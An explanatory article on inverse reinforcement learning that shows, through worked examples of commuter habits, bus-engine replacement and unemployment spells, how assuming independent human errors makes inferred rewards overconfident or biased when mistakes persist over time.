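# How mistakes that persist over time distort the rewards inferred from human demonstrations

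## How rewards are inferred from behaviour, and where independence is assumed

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that estimate what a person wants from records of their behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores states or actions by how much someone values them, and searches for behaviour that scores well. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by contrast, defined IRL as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. IRL suits tasks that people can perform more easily than they can describe. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list navigation in Google Maps and self-driving cars in heavy traffic among its uses.

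People seldom behave optimally, so a usable method needs some account of their mistakes. Most methods assume that mistakes are independent, meaning that once the observer knows the situation and what the person wants, one mistake does not help predict the next. This assumption enters the mathematics in more than one place and is not always stated.

### A ride to work

A woman's morning cycle ride to work can be modelled as a Markov decision process. The junction she is at is the state, and the turnings she can take are the actions. Each turning leads to another junction, usually a predictable one. The model requires that the next state depend only on the present state and action. One ride from home to office is an episode, and the sequence of junctions and turnings along the way is a trajectory. Her policy gives the probability that she takes each turning at each junction. Her reward function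 might subtract one point for every minute on the road, and more for riding in heavy traffic.

An observer who wants to know how large that further charge is can use a GPS log of her rides as a set of demonstrations. Even a perfect log of perfect riding would not be enough to determine it, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every route optimal, as Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The observer therefore has to add a behavioural model, a rule that links rewards to policies. According to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, most current algorithms assume that the person is optimal, is Boltzmann-rational, or maximises causal entropy along with reward. The first model rules out mistakes, while the other two allow them but assume they are independent.

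### From one turning to a whole record

Boltzmann rationality is the model in which better options are exponentially more likely, but any option can occur. For a single action it reads

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a)).

Here R is the reward function, and Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly she favours actions with higher Q. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best action.

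Suppose the cyclist reaches a bakery from which the main road takes 12 minutes and the canal path takes 14. If she cares only about time, the two Q-values are −12 and −14. With β = 0.5 she takes the main road 73% of the time, and with β = 2 she takes it 98% of the time. Now suppose that heavy traffic bothers her as much as five extra minutes would. The main road's Q-value drops to −17, and at β = 0.5 she takes the canal path 82% of the time. She is about three times as likely to take the canal path under the second reward function as under the first (82% against 27%). If the observer sees her take it, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of the second reward function by that factor.

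A ride contains many turnings, and the observer needs a probability for all of them together. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, multiplied:

P(record | R) ∝ P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R).

They called this step an independence assumption and justified it by saying that the expert's policy is stationary, meaning it does not change over time or depend on earlier actions or observations.

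The product requires more than a stationary policy. Two cyclists could have the same reward, yet one always turns left at the bakery and the other always turns right. Both policies are stationary. If the observer already knew which policy was in use, today's turn would give no further information about tomorrow's. But the product conditions on the reward, which the cyclists share, so a left turn today reveals which cyclist this is and predicts a left turn tomorrow. The product therefore holds only if the reward fully determines the policy. The Boltzmann formula meets this requirement by assigning exactly one policy to each reward function and each β.

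The first experiments with the method already departed from this condition. Ramachandran and Amir used two simulated demonstrators: a learner whose training they stopped before it reached the optimal policy, and a planner that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Both kinds of demonstrator tend to repeat an error when they return to the same state. The Bayesian method still recovered rewards substantially better than Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm, but this comparison is of little help in judging the independence assumption because neither method allowed for repeated errors.

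### Scoring whole routes

Modelling whole routes, rather than dividing the ride into separate turnings, does not necessarily avoid the problem. Ziebart and colleagues proposed such a model, maximum-entropy IRL, in which the probability of an entire trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward (β is absorbed into the scale of the reward). Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and routes with higher rewards are exponentially more likely.

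The per-action and whole-route models can assign different probabilities to the same routes. Suppose there are three equally good routes, where the first fork separates route 3 from the other two and a later fork separates routes 1 and 2. The per-action model gives each branch at a fork a 50% probability, so route 3 gets 50% and the others 25% each. The whole-route model gives each route a third. On Pittsburgh taxi trips held back for testing, the whole-route model's top prediction matched 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 77.3% for the per-action model.

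Yet the whole-route model is also a set of separate lotteries, with different odds. When each action leads to one certain next state, this takes a few lines to show. Let W(s) be the sum, over every possible way of finishing the ride from s, of the exponential of the reward still to come. The probability of taking action a in state s, which leads to s′, is the share of that sum belonging to routes that begin with a:

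π(a | s) = exp(r(s, a)) × W(s′) / W(s).

When these probabilities are multiplied along a route, each intermediate W cancels because it appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. No reward remains to be earned at the destination, so the last W equals 1 and the product is exp(total reward) / W(start), the whole-route formula. In the three-route example, the policy takes route 3 with probability one third at the first fork and splits evenly at the second. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) proves the same equivalence in the other direction, starting from the policy. In rides with a fixed number of steps, the probabilities may also depend on how many steps remain, but they never depend on what she did at the previous junction.

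Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) point out in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* that, under the Boltzmann model, past actions therefore do not help to predict the next one, given the current state. Their example is a commuter who takes a longer route four days in a row. If the observer knows that the commuter wants only a short walk, the model still predicts the shorter route for day five, with the same confidence as on day one.

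Chance in the environment complicates the calculation. If a shortcut sometimes ends in a puncture, a formula that scores whole trajectories will credit the rider with the lucky outcome, as though she could choose it, and Gleave and Toyer show that this makes the modelled person a seeker of risks. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, repaired the model by measuring the randomness of each action given only what the person could have known at that moment. The resulting policy comes from a recursion that runs backwards from the end of the ride:

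- Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + the average of V(s′) over the possible next states;
- V(s) = log of the sum over actions of exp(Q(s, a));
- π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Independence here follows from the set-up rather than being imposed. The optimisation ranges over policies that may use the entire history of states and actions, but its solution depends only on the current state. This is because the rewards add up step by step, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the policy only has to match the average features of the demonstrations, such as minutes in traffic per ride. Any policy with a memory can therefore be replaced by one without, with the same averages and at least as much randomness. Maximising entropy thus removes any tendency to repeat earlier choices, unless the averages require it.

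### What is independent, and of what

In all of these models, the states depend on one another. Where the cyclist is at 8:20 depends on where she turned at 8:15, and her turns depend on each other through the places they lead to. The full probability of a record therefore includes a factor for each transition from one state to the next. Bajgar and colleagues explain that the likelihood can omit these factors because they are the same for every candidate reward function, so they cancel when the observer compares candidates.

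The model assumes that errors are independent of one another once the state and reward are known. At each junction, it compares a driver's turn with the one that would serve her best, and treats any difference as a new random draw from the same distribution.

In IRL, the observer does not know the reward, so past actions inform predictions, but only by changing the estimate of the reward. A week of left turns at the bakery changes the forecast for next week because it changes the estimate of what she likes about turning left. If she turns left out of habit, the model can explain the repeated turns only as a preference or a run of coincidences, and coincidence becomes less plausible with each repetition. A worked example can show exactly how quickly this happens.

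### Why researchers adopted it

Independence is assumed largely because it is convenient. An unrestricted model of twenty left-or-right choices needs more than a million probabilities, while the Boltzmann model needs only the Q-values, which follow from the reward, and one other number, β. Ramachandran and Amir call their distribution "easy to reason with". Independence also makes the probability of a record a product over its steps, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so a computer can process a long record one step at a time. Ziebart and colleagues worked with a road network of more than 300,000 segments, in which the number of routes grows exponentially with their length. Because their model splits into choices at single states, a recursion much like the one for W gives the expected traffic on every segment without listing complete routes.

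*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) also gives a principled defence of the Boltzmann rule, deriving it for a person whose choices are, on average, within some margin of the best. Among all distributions with that average, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, so it adds the least to what the observer has already assumed. A wider margin means a lower β. This is a good argument if the observer knows nothing else about the person, but an observer who knows that people repeat their mistakes has information that the average quality of choices does not capture.

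This assumption is still common. Bajgar and colleagues, whose method handles two Atari games and learns from raw pixels, assume that the expert's actions are independent of one another given the optimal Q-values. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formulates learning fraudsters' rewards as maximising a sum of log-probabilities, one for each action. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, use the 2007 likelihood for records pooled from several people and infer from the data how many different reward functions the group holds. Their model can represent differences between riders only as differences in what they want, so it could assign different reward functions to two riders who want the same things but have opposite habits.

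### Ways for a mistake to last

A persistent error is a mistake whose cause lasts over several actions, so the errors are correlated in time even after the observer accounts for state and reward. The cause is usually a latent variable, which affects the recorded behaviour but is not itself recorded. If the observer could see this variable and add it to the state, the errors might well become independent.

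*A fixed habit* is tied to a place or situation. The cyclist turns left at the bakery because she always has, even though a new bridge made the right turn quicker long ago. She repeats the error every time she reaches the bakery, perhaps for years, though she may ride faultlessly everywhere else. Laidlaw and Dragan list biases, muscle memory and limited computing power among the reasons people are consistent in this way. In their model, a person samples a whole policy once and then keeps to it.

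*A bad plan* causes errors in different states. One morning she has a parcel to post and a key to collect, and although she knows the streets well, she chooses an order that takes her across town twice. Each turn follows the plan correctly, but nearly every one is wrong compared with the best route from that junction. The errors stop when she finishes the errands or reconsiders the plan.

In *a careless spell*, her chance of error rises for a while, but she doesn't keep making the same mistake. She has slept badly, and for twenty minutes she misses turnings of all kinds, as if β had fallen and then recovered. A model with a single β for the whole record averages the good stretches with the bad.

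*A false belief* leads a person to make choices that would be sensible if the belief were true. A rider who wrongly thinks a bridge is closed will keep going around it until she sees someone cross. Similarly, a person may still be learning what is worth wanting. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models such a person as choosing by the Boltzmann rule from a current estimate of the reward, which may be wrong at first. The total error in the estimates may grow over time, but more slowly than the number of choices, so the average error approaches zero. Early choices share the early misjudgement, so an observer who takes them at face value learns what the person used to think was worth wanting.

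*An outside disturbance* leaves her judgement intact. A steady crosswind pushes the bicycle towards the kerb for a mile, and a log records her position every second. The wind changes little from one second to the next, so the deviations all point the same way. An observer who treats each recorded position as a free choice will conclude that she likes riding near the kerb.

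## One repeated mistake, counted once or counted every time

A fixed habit is the easiest persistent error to quantify. Laidlaw and Dragan used their commuter's four identical trips to predict the fifth, but an observer can also use the same trips to infer what she values. The version below has two routes instead of their three. Its numbers are illustrative, and the arithmetic is not theirs.

She walks by route A on all four days. Under hypothesis 1, route B is worth one unit of reward more to her than A. Under hypothesis 2, A is worth one unit more than B. Because B is shorter and most people like a short walk, the observer gives hypothesis 2 a prior probability of 0.1. The rationality coefficient β is 2.

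### Four mornings on route A

For a single morning, the Boltzmann rule gives

- P(A | hypothesis 1) = 1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.119
- P(A | hypothesis 2) = e² / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.881

One trip by route A is therefore e², or about 7.4, times as likely under hypothesis 2.

An observer who assumes independent errors multiplies four of these probabilities. The record has a probability of 0.119⁴ ≈ 0.0002 under hypothesis 1 and 0.881⁴ ≈ 0.60 under hypothesis 2, and the ratio between them is (e²)⁴ = e⁸, about 2,981. The prior odds on hypothesis 2 were one to nine, so the new odds are 2,981 / 9 ≈ 331 to one, which gives hypothesis 2 a probability of 331/332, or about 0.997.

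Now suppose she chose once, on the first morning, and has repeated the choice ever since. The first trip still favours hypothesis 2 by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4. The other three trips would have been by route A under either hypothesis, so each contributes a factor of 1. The odds of hypothesis 2 are 7.4 / 9 ≈ 0.82 to one, which is a probability of 0.45.

A commuter might also fall between these extremes. Each morning she repeats yesterday's route with probability 0.8, and otherwise chooses afresh by the Boltzmann rule. The first morning again contributes 7.4. On each later morning she can end up on A either by repeating or by choosing it again:

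- P(A again | hypothesis 1) = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.119 ≈ 0.824
- P(A again | hypothesis 2) = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.881 ≈ 0.976

The ratio is about 1.185, and three such mornings give 1.185³ ≈ 1.66. The full record favours hypothesis 2 by a factor of 7.39 × 1.66 ≈ 12.3, which brings the odds on it to 1.37 to one and its probability to 0.58.

The gap widens as the record grows. If she never leaves route A, the probability of hypothesis 2 goes as follows:

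| Days on route A | Independent errors | Repeats with probability 0.8 | Chose once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 10 | above 0.9999999 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| 40 | above 0.9999999 | 0.998 | 0.45 |

With the partial habit, it takes 37 days to gather as much evidence as the first observer gets in four. A change of route would be far more informative than another repeat. If this commuter took B on day five, she must have made a new choice, so that one trip would divide the odds by the full 7.4.

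In a hypothetical town of 1,000 commuters, 100 prefer A, and everyone chose a route once and kept to it. About 88 of those 100 walk by A, and so do about 107 of the 900 who prefer B. After four days the first observer is 99.7% sure that each of these 195 people prefers A, but is wrong about 107 of them.

Counting a repeated choice once can also be wrong. The figure of 0.45 assumes that she took no more care over a choice that would last four days than over one that would last a single morning. If she had weighed up all four days together, the stakes would have been four units instead of one, and β = 2 would give e⁸ again. Laidlaw and Dragan's distribution over policies is closer to this second case, because it weights a policy by its total expected reward. So a habit that someone adopted after careful thought deserves much more weight than one they fell into.

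### Commuters who had not found their best route

Some real commuters keep to a route that they turn out not to prefer. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) followed about 18,000 regular morning travellers on the London Underground through a two-day strike in February 2014, which closed 171 of the 270 stations at least part of the time. Nearly 7,000 of them had used the same pair of stations on all ten working days that the researchers checked before the strike. With the numbers from the example above, ten identical trips would multiply an observer's odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million.

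A week after normal service resumed, some of these people were still not making their usual journey. The share was 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had changed their journey during the strike than among those who had not. That figure uses the researchers' preferred measure of whom the strike affected, and their other measures gave differences of between 1.2 and 2.8 points. All the old routes were open again, which suggests that these travellers had found a journey they preferred and could have been taking before the strike.

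Five points is not a large share, and most of the habitual commuters went back to their old journey. The data don't show which of them went back because it was best and which simply resumed the habit. Still, the strike made commuters choose afresh, which is what an observer would most like to make them do.

### How much a long record is worth

The simplest harm from ignoring persistence is overconfidence. Suppose an observer averages m actions by one person, each with variance σ², and every pair of actions has correlation ρ. The variance of the sum consists of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by m² gives

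variance of the average = (σ² / m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The first factor is what an observer who assumes independence would report. The second is the design effect, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses to calculate how many students a trial needs when it assigns whole seminar groups, rather than individuals, to a treatment. Dividing m by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent actions that would be equally informative. It equals m when ρ = 0 and falls to 1 when ρ = 1, however long the record is, as with the commuter who chose once.

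Even a moderate correlation greatly reduces the information in a long record. *Lifestyle counseling during pregnancy and offspring weight development* has 13 repeated measurements per child and a within-child correlation of 0.57. The design effect is 1 + 12 × 0.57 = 7.84, so the 13 measurements are worth about 1.7 independent ones. More measurements of the same child could not raise that number above 1/0.57, or about 1.75, but measuring a second child once would raise it by 1.

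The formula assumes that an action is as strongly correlated with one a year later as with the next one, but for many persistent errors the correlation fades over time. For the commuter who repeats with probability 0.8, the correlation is 0.8 between neighbouring days, 0.64 between days two apart, and so on. Over a long record, the variance is 1 + 2 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …) = 9 times what it would be if the days were independent. Nine days of her walking therefore give as much information as one independent day, but the effective sample size keeps growing as the record gets longer.

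When the true variance is nine times what an observer assumes, the correct margin of error is three times as wide as the one the observer calculates. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) gives a simple example. An observer estimates an average, assuming that each measurement has variance 1 when it really has variance σ². The Bayesian interval has the right centre, but its width reflects the assumed variance. If σ is 3, an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time contains it about 49% of the time. The same problem arises when an observer uses a long record to estimate how often this commuter takes route A and treats the days as independent.

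### Preferences that look weaker than they are

Pooling many people helps with overconfidence, but it can make the inferred reward difference too small. Suppose B is worth one unit more than A to everyone. With β = 2, the log-odds of choosing B are 2 and each person takes B 88% of the time. Now suppose three commuters have habits, unrelated to reward, that add −2, 0 and +2 to those log-odds. They take B 50%, 88% and 98% of the time, which averages 79%. An observer who doesn't know about the habits converts 79% back into log-odds and gets 1.3 instead of 2.

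The estimate falls even though the habits balance, because the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities flattens near 100%. A habit in favour of B raises a share of 88% by only 10 points, while an equal habit against B lowers it by 38.

Zeger, Liang and Albert (1988), in *Models for Longitudinal Data*, gave an approximate formula for biases that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ on the log-odds scale:

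estimated coefficient ≈ true coefficient / √(1 + 0.346σ²).

For σ = 2, the denominator is √2.38 ≈ 1.54, so the estimate is about 0.65 of the true value. Observing more commuters of the same kind does not correct this, because the observer already measures the average share correctly.

The smaller coefficient correctly describes how the crowd's average behaviour responds when one route improves, but it understates how strongly any one commuter responds. Liang and Zeger (1986), working on repeated measurements, deliberately modelled crowd averages like this one and left open how one person's responses relate to one another. Whether the smaller coefficient counts as an error depends on whether the observer wants to know about the crowd or the individual commuter.

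If every coefficient shrinks by the same factor, the damage to reward inference may be slight. The observer would conclude that people are less rational than they are, but would still get the trade-off between a minute of walking and a minute in traffic about right. The distortion is worse when habits are stronger in some of the data than in the rest. If an observer estimated the coefficient for time from familiar streets, where habits vary this much, and the coefficient for traffic from unfamiliar streets, where people have no habits, traffic would appear about one and a half times as bad relative to time as it really is.

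### Settling on the least bad wrong answer

Even a large sample need not expose a wrong model, because Bayes' rule only compares the given hypotheses with one another. One way to follow the comparison is to give each hypothesis a daily penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. For a commuter who always takes A, the daily penalty is −log 0.119 ≈ 2.13 for hypothesis 1 and −log 0.881 ≈ 0.13 for hypothesis 2. The difference is 2, so the odds on hypothesis 2 grow by a factor of e² every day, whether or not either hypothesis is true.

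In general, the inference comes to favor the hypothesis with the lowest average penalty. A hypothesis's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real process is the amount by which its average penalty exceeds the lowest that any model could achieve. Kleijn and van der Vaart describe how the posterior shrinks around the hypothesis with the smallest divergence as observations accumulate. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proved versions of their theorem that need no technical smoothness conditions, provided that the log-likelihood is concave in the unknown quantity. The log-likelihood is concave in the logistic model of a choice between two routes.

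Several hypotheses may tie for least wrong. Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that the posterior can then become confined to those hypotheses without settling among them. If the commuter tosses a fair coin every morning, for example, both hypotheses are equally wrong. Each trip moves the log-odds up or down by 2, and after 100 days they are typically about 20 away from where they started. The observer is then almost certain of one hypothesis, and after enough further mornings will be almost certain of the other.

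These early results assumed independent observations, an assumption that persistent mistakes can violate. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) extended them to data with complicated dependence, using the rate at which the divergence grows over time. One of the main requirements is that each hypothesis's average penalty settles to a limit. In the paper's running example, a process with a hidden state produces 1s only in blocks of even length, a pattern that none of the candidate models can reproduce exactly. Convergence still follows, but only under conditions that involve both the prior and the process that produced the data.

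When every hypothesis is wrong, the one that best predicts actions may not have the most accurate reward. In an essay on inverse reinforcement learning with a wrong model of the person, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which she likes boring tasks predicts 99% of her actions correctly, and a model that has the right goal but some detail of her plan wrong might predict fewer.

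In a more ordinary simulated case, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work that she may care about, and she puts it off until the last possible day. After six days, an observer who assumes that she is optimal apart from random noise is very confident that the result matters less to her than the tedium. When she finally does the work, the observer attributes the whole sequence to a high level of noise, and the estimate of how much she cares returns almost to its starting value. An observer who allows for procrastination never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

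If the commuter never leaves route A, watching her for more days makes the observer more confident but no more accurate. If she prefers B but happened to choose A on the first morning, as 12% of such people would, an observer who assumes her daily choices are independent becomes certain of the wrong hypothesis. In this example, though, the absence of any trips by B is a warning sign, because even hypothesis 2 predicts about 12 in 100 days, and the chance of seeing none is about three in a million.

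An observer who also estimates β loses this warning, because a preference for A with a very large β fits the record perfectly. If she prefers B, the best fit is β = 0, which treats every trip as a coin toss and gives ten days on A a probability of 1 in 1,024. An observer who sees one person at one fork in the road can't distinguish a fixed habit from a strong preference. To do that, the observer has to see her elsewhere or see her forced to choose again.

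Adding more people reduces the error only if their mistakes have separate causes. Larcom and colleagues found that the strike had a stronger effect on travellers from areas where the Tube map distorts distances more. If a map misleads everyone in the same direction, the error does not average out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar point about people who compare pairs of answers from a language model. If a fraction f of the ratings come from people in a state that shifts their chance of preferring one answer by δ, the average chance shifts by fδ. Correlation between raters does not change that shift, and collecting more ratings with the same f does not reduce it.

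### When the average is still right

Persistence does not have to bias the estimate. Under hypothesis 1, the commuter who repeats with probability 0.8 takes A on the first day with probability 0.119. Her probability of taking it on the second day is 0.8 × 0.119 + 0.2 × 0.119, which is again 0.119, and the same holds for every later day. Each day's choice, taken alone, follows the Boltzmann rule exactly, even though the days depend on one another. Over a long enough record she takes A about 12% of the time, so an observer who assumes independence recovers the right preference. A large group of people who each chose once would give the same 12%.

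Estrella and Rodrigues (1998) make the corresponding argument for probit models in *Consistent Covariance Matrix Estimation in Probit Models with Autocorrelated Errors*. Probit models are closely related to the logistic model, and economists have used them to forecast recessions. If the model gives the right probability for each period taken alone, the usual estimates still approach the true coefficients as the sample grows, even when errors persist, but the usual standard errors remain incorrect.

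This is compatible with the shrinkage described above. A probit model can determine coefficients only relative to the total noise, and Estrella and Rodrigues count the persistent part as noise. The estimate is still too small for someone who wants the coefficient relative to a person's momentary noise alone.

In their simulations, with 10,000 runs for each setting, the ordinary standard errors did comparatively well if either the errors or the explanatory variable showed no persistence. Correcting them helped most when both were strongly persistent. An example would be a cyclist who keeps leaning left on a road where the traffic also stays on one side for miles. With only 100 observations, no method worked very well when both persisted. Even in large samples, the corrections could be badly off if the correlation between successive errors was as high as 0.8 and faded only gradually.

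The argument also requires that the errors average zero whatever situations the person meets. This condition fails if a mistake changes the situations that follow, as when a crosswind leaves a cyclist closer to the kerb for her next decision. It also fails if a lasting hidden cause affects both people's choices and the circumstances in which they make them. Economists have measured this source of bias in decisions about when to replace bus engines.

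## Bus engines: what economists found when unobserved causes persist

Economists also infer rewards from behaviour, using dynamic discrete choice models. These describe someone who repeatedly picks from a short list of options, knowing that each choice affects the situation they face next. The standard example is *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), which studies how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace an engine. In a footnote, Rust called this an "inverse" problem, because he inferred the objective from the replacements, whereas operations researchers derived the best replacement policy from a given objective. Ng and Russell published their algorithms thirteen years later.

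### Harold Zurcher's decisions

Every month, Zurcher could keep a bus's engine or put in a rebuilt one. A replacement cost about $8,000 at 1985 prices. An old engine cost more to run and was more likely to break down and annoy passengers. Rust had ten years of odometer readings and replacement dates but no figures for running costs or breakdowns, so he used Zurcher's choices to estimate how fast Zurcher thought those costs rose with mileage.

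If only mileage mattered, the best policy would be to replace every engine at the same mileage, but Zurcher replaced engines at anywhere from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. Rust explained the spread by assuming that Zurcher had information the statistician lacked, such as whether an engine was knocking that month. He thought it inconsistent to add a random error to each decision instead, because the model would then assume both that Zurcher optimised and that he randomly failed to. In Rust's model, each option i has a reward u(x, i) that depends on the mileage x, plus a term ε(i) that the statistician doesn't observe, and Zurcher always picks the best option given both.

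Rust then had to say how ε changes over time. His conditional independence assumption is

p(x′, ε′ | x, ε, i) = q(ε′ | x′) × p(x′ | x, i),

where a prime marks next month's value. According to the first factor, next month's ε does not depend on this month's once the mileage is known. According to the second, this month's ε can affect next month's mileage only through the decision to keep or replace the engine. An engine that knocks in March is therefore no more likely to knock in April than any other engine with the same mileage. Rust admitted that this was "a strong assumption".

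In return, Rust could calculate the value of the future from mileage alone. If ε also follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities P(i | x) are those of the maximum-causal-entropy model of Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, except that Rust's formula for Q multiplies the average value of next month's state by a discount factor, the weight on next month's rewards relative to this month's. The Boltzmann model differs only in calculating Q as if every later choice will be optimal. A wider spread of ε has the same effect as a lower β. The probability of a bus's whole record is again a product over months.

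Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out this equivalence and explain where the interpretations differ. Economists assume that Zurcher never randomises and that his choices look random only because the observer sees less than he does. Maximum-entropy IRL models the person as having a direct preference for randomising. Norets and Shimizu (2023), in *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, say that applied economists still mostly use the Gumbel version, largely because it makes the calculations much easier.

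### An engine that keeps knocking

In practice, an engine that knocks in March will probably knock in April. Lasting habits shrank the estimates for the commuters, but lasting engine faults do more than that, because Zurcher replaces the bad engines. The engines that reach a high mileage are therefore mostly sound, and an observer who can't see their condition will underestimate the cost of wear.

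Suppose, for illustration, that half of all engines are weak, and that Zurcher replaces 50% of the weak engines and 10% of the sound ones in their early years. Wear later raises the log-odds of replacement by 1 for both kinds, so he replaces 73% of the weak engines still running and 23% of the sound ones. If each engine's condition changed at random between the two periods, the overall replacement rate would rise from 30% to 48%, and an observer who ignored condition would estimate the effect of wear at 0.77. If condition lasts, only 36% of the engines still running are weak, so the overall rate rises only to 41% and the estimate falls to 0.48, less than half the true value of 1.

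The second part of Rust's assumption could also fail in Madison. The company moved older buses to charter work and low-mileage routes, so the condition of a bus could affect how far it traveled. Rust acknowledged the problem and limited his estimates to the 104 most recently acquired buses, which fell into four groups with fairly uniform use within each.

Barzegary and Yoganarasimhan (2022), in *A Recursive Partitioning Approach for Dynamic Discrete Choice Modeling*, measured such biases in simulated versions of Zurcher's problem. They gave each bus an extra variable with four levels, which the manager could see. Depending on the design, the level changed the replacement cost, the mileage that the bus added each period, both or neither. It stayed fixed for each bus, took a new random value every period, or had an even chance each period of moving to the next level. That made twelve designs,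 and they simulated each one 100 times with 400 buses over 100 periods. The true maintenance cost per unit of mileage was 0.200. An estimator that ignored the extra variable gave these averages:

| The ignored variable affects | New value each period | Changes half the time | Fixed for each bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.200 | 0.199 | 0.200 |
| Mileage only | 0.185 | 0.174 | 0.178 |
| Replacement cost only | 0.171 | 0.170 | 0.165 |
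| Both | 0.149 | 0.123 | 0.135 |

Leaving the variable out caused no bias when it affected neither the manager's costs nor the mileage, even if it was persistent. This is only partly reassuring, because such a variable doesn't influence the manager's choices. When the variable affected only mileage, the bias reached 13%, because the manager knew which buses were about to travel far and allowed for it, but the estimation did not include this information.

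The table also shows that a hidden influence can cause bias without persisting. When the variable affected only the replacement cost and took a new value every period, the estimated maintenance cost was 15% too low. The estimated replacement cost was also about 15% too low, so the ratio of maintenance cost to replacement cost was almost exactly right. When the variable affected both replacement cost and mileage, persistence increased the error in that ratio, from about 17% too low with new values each period to about 31% too low with a fixed value for each bus. Anyone who used the fixed-value estimates to plan replacements would run engines for too long.

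### When the past seems to cause the present

People who have been unemployed once are more likely to be unemployed again. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguished two explanations. One is state dependence, in which unemployment itself may make the next spell more likely, for example by eroding a person's skills. The other is that people may differ in some lasting way that is missing from the data, so the same people keep losing their jobs for the same reason. In that case past unemployment predicts future unemployment without causing it, and the apparent state dependence is spurious.

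In a simple example, half of a population works in 90% of years and the other half in 10%, and each person's chance of working does not depend on whether they worked the year before. Nine in ten of those who work this year belong to the first group, so 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them will work next year, compared with 18% of those who do not work this year. A model that treats everyone as alike would attribute the whole 64-point gap to this year's work, although it comes entirely from the difference between the two groups.

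Aguirregabiria and Carro (2021), in *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, simulated the error with 1,000 people who each made four yes-or-no choices, and ran each design 1,000 times. A person's log-odds of choosing yes were α if the previous choice was no and α + h if it was yes, where α is a lasting difference between people and h is the true effect of the previous choice. With two types of people, an estimator that ignored α gave an average of −0.60 when h was −1, and 1.41 when h was 1. With a wider, continuous spread of α, it gave 1.72 when h was −1, and 3.25 when h was 1. The 1.72 has the wrong sign, implying that a previous yes made another yes more likely when it actually made one less likely. Aguirregabiria and Carro reported biases of between 41% and 270% of the true value.

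There is a way to estimate h without knowing anyone's α. Take the records *no, no, yes, yes* and *no, yes, no, yes*. Both begin with no, end with yes and contain two of each. Given the first choice, their probabilities are

- P(no → no) × P(no → yes) × P(yes → yes), and
- P(no → yes) × P(yes → no) × P(no → yes).

In the logistic model, the probability of the first record divided by that of the second is e^h for everyone, because α cancels. If past choices have no effect, the two records are equally common. An estimator built on comparisons like this came within 2% of the true h on average in every design, though its estimates varied more from sample to sample.

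Aguirregabiria and Carro also applied it to 9,562 ketchup purchases by 996 households in Sioux Falls, South Dakota. A household that had just bought the store brand bought it again 27% of the time, although the brand's overall share was under 6%. The previous purchase accounted for only about two points of that gap of about 22 points, and lasting differences between households accounted for the rest.

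A term like h could be added to the standard IRL likelihood to try to capture habit, but because of Heckman's problem, it would also absorb any lasting difference in what people want. The model could then misclassify a real preference as a habit.

The same confusion arises in studies of competing firms. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, a survey by Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), describes two studies of local markets. In both, ignoring lasting differences between the markets made rivals seem much less harmful to profits than they were, probably because a good location attracts several firms at once. According to the survey, in most applications of this kind the data can easily reject the assumption that unobserved influences are independent over time.

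### Letting the hidden cause last

The most common remedy is to assume a small number of hidden types. *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2026) uses it for firms in local markets, where each market has a type that is settled at the start and never changes. For buses, the probability of one record becomes

P(record) = Σₘ wₘ × P(i₁ | x₁, m) × P(i₂ | x₂, m) × … × P(iₙ | xₙ, m),

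where wₘ is the share of buses of type m. The average over types comes after the multiplication over months, so one type has to account for the whole record. A commuter's fourth trip by the same route then adds little, because the first three have already indicated her type.

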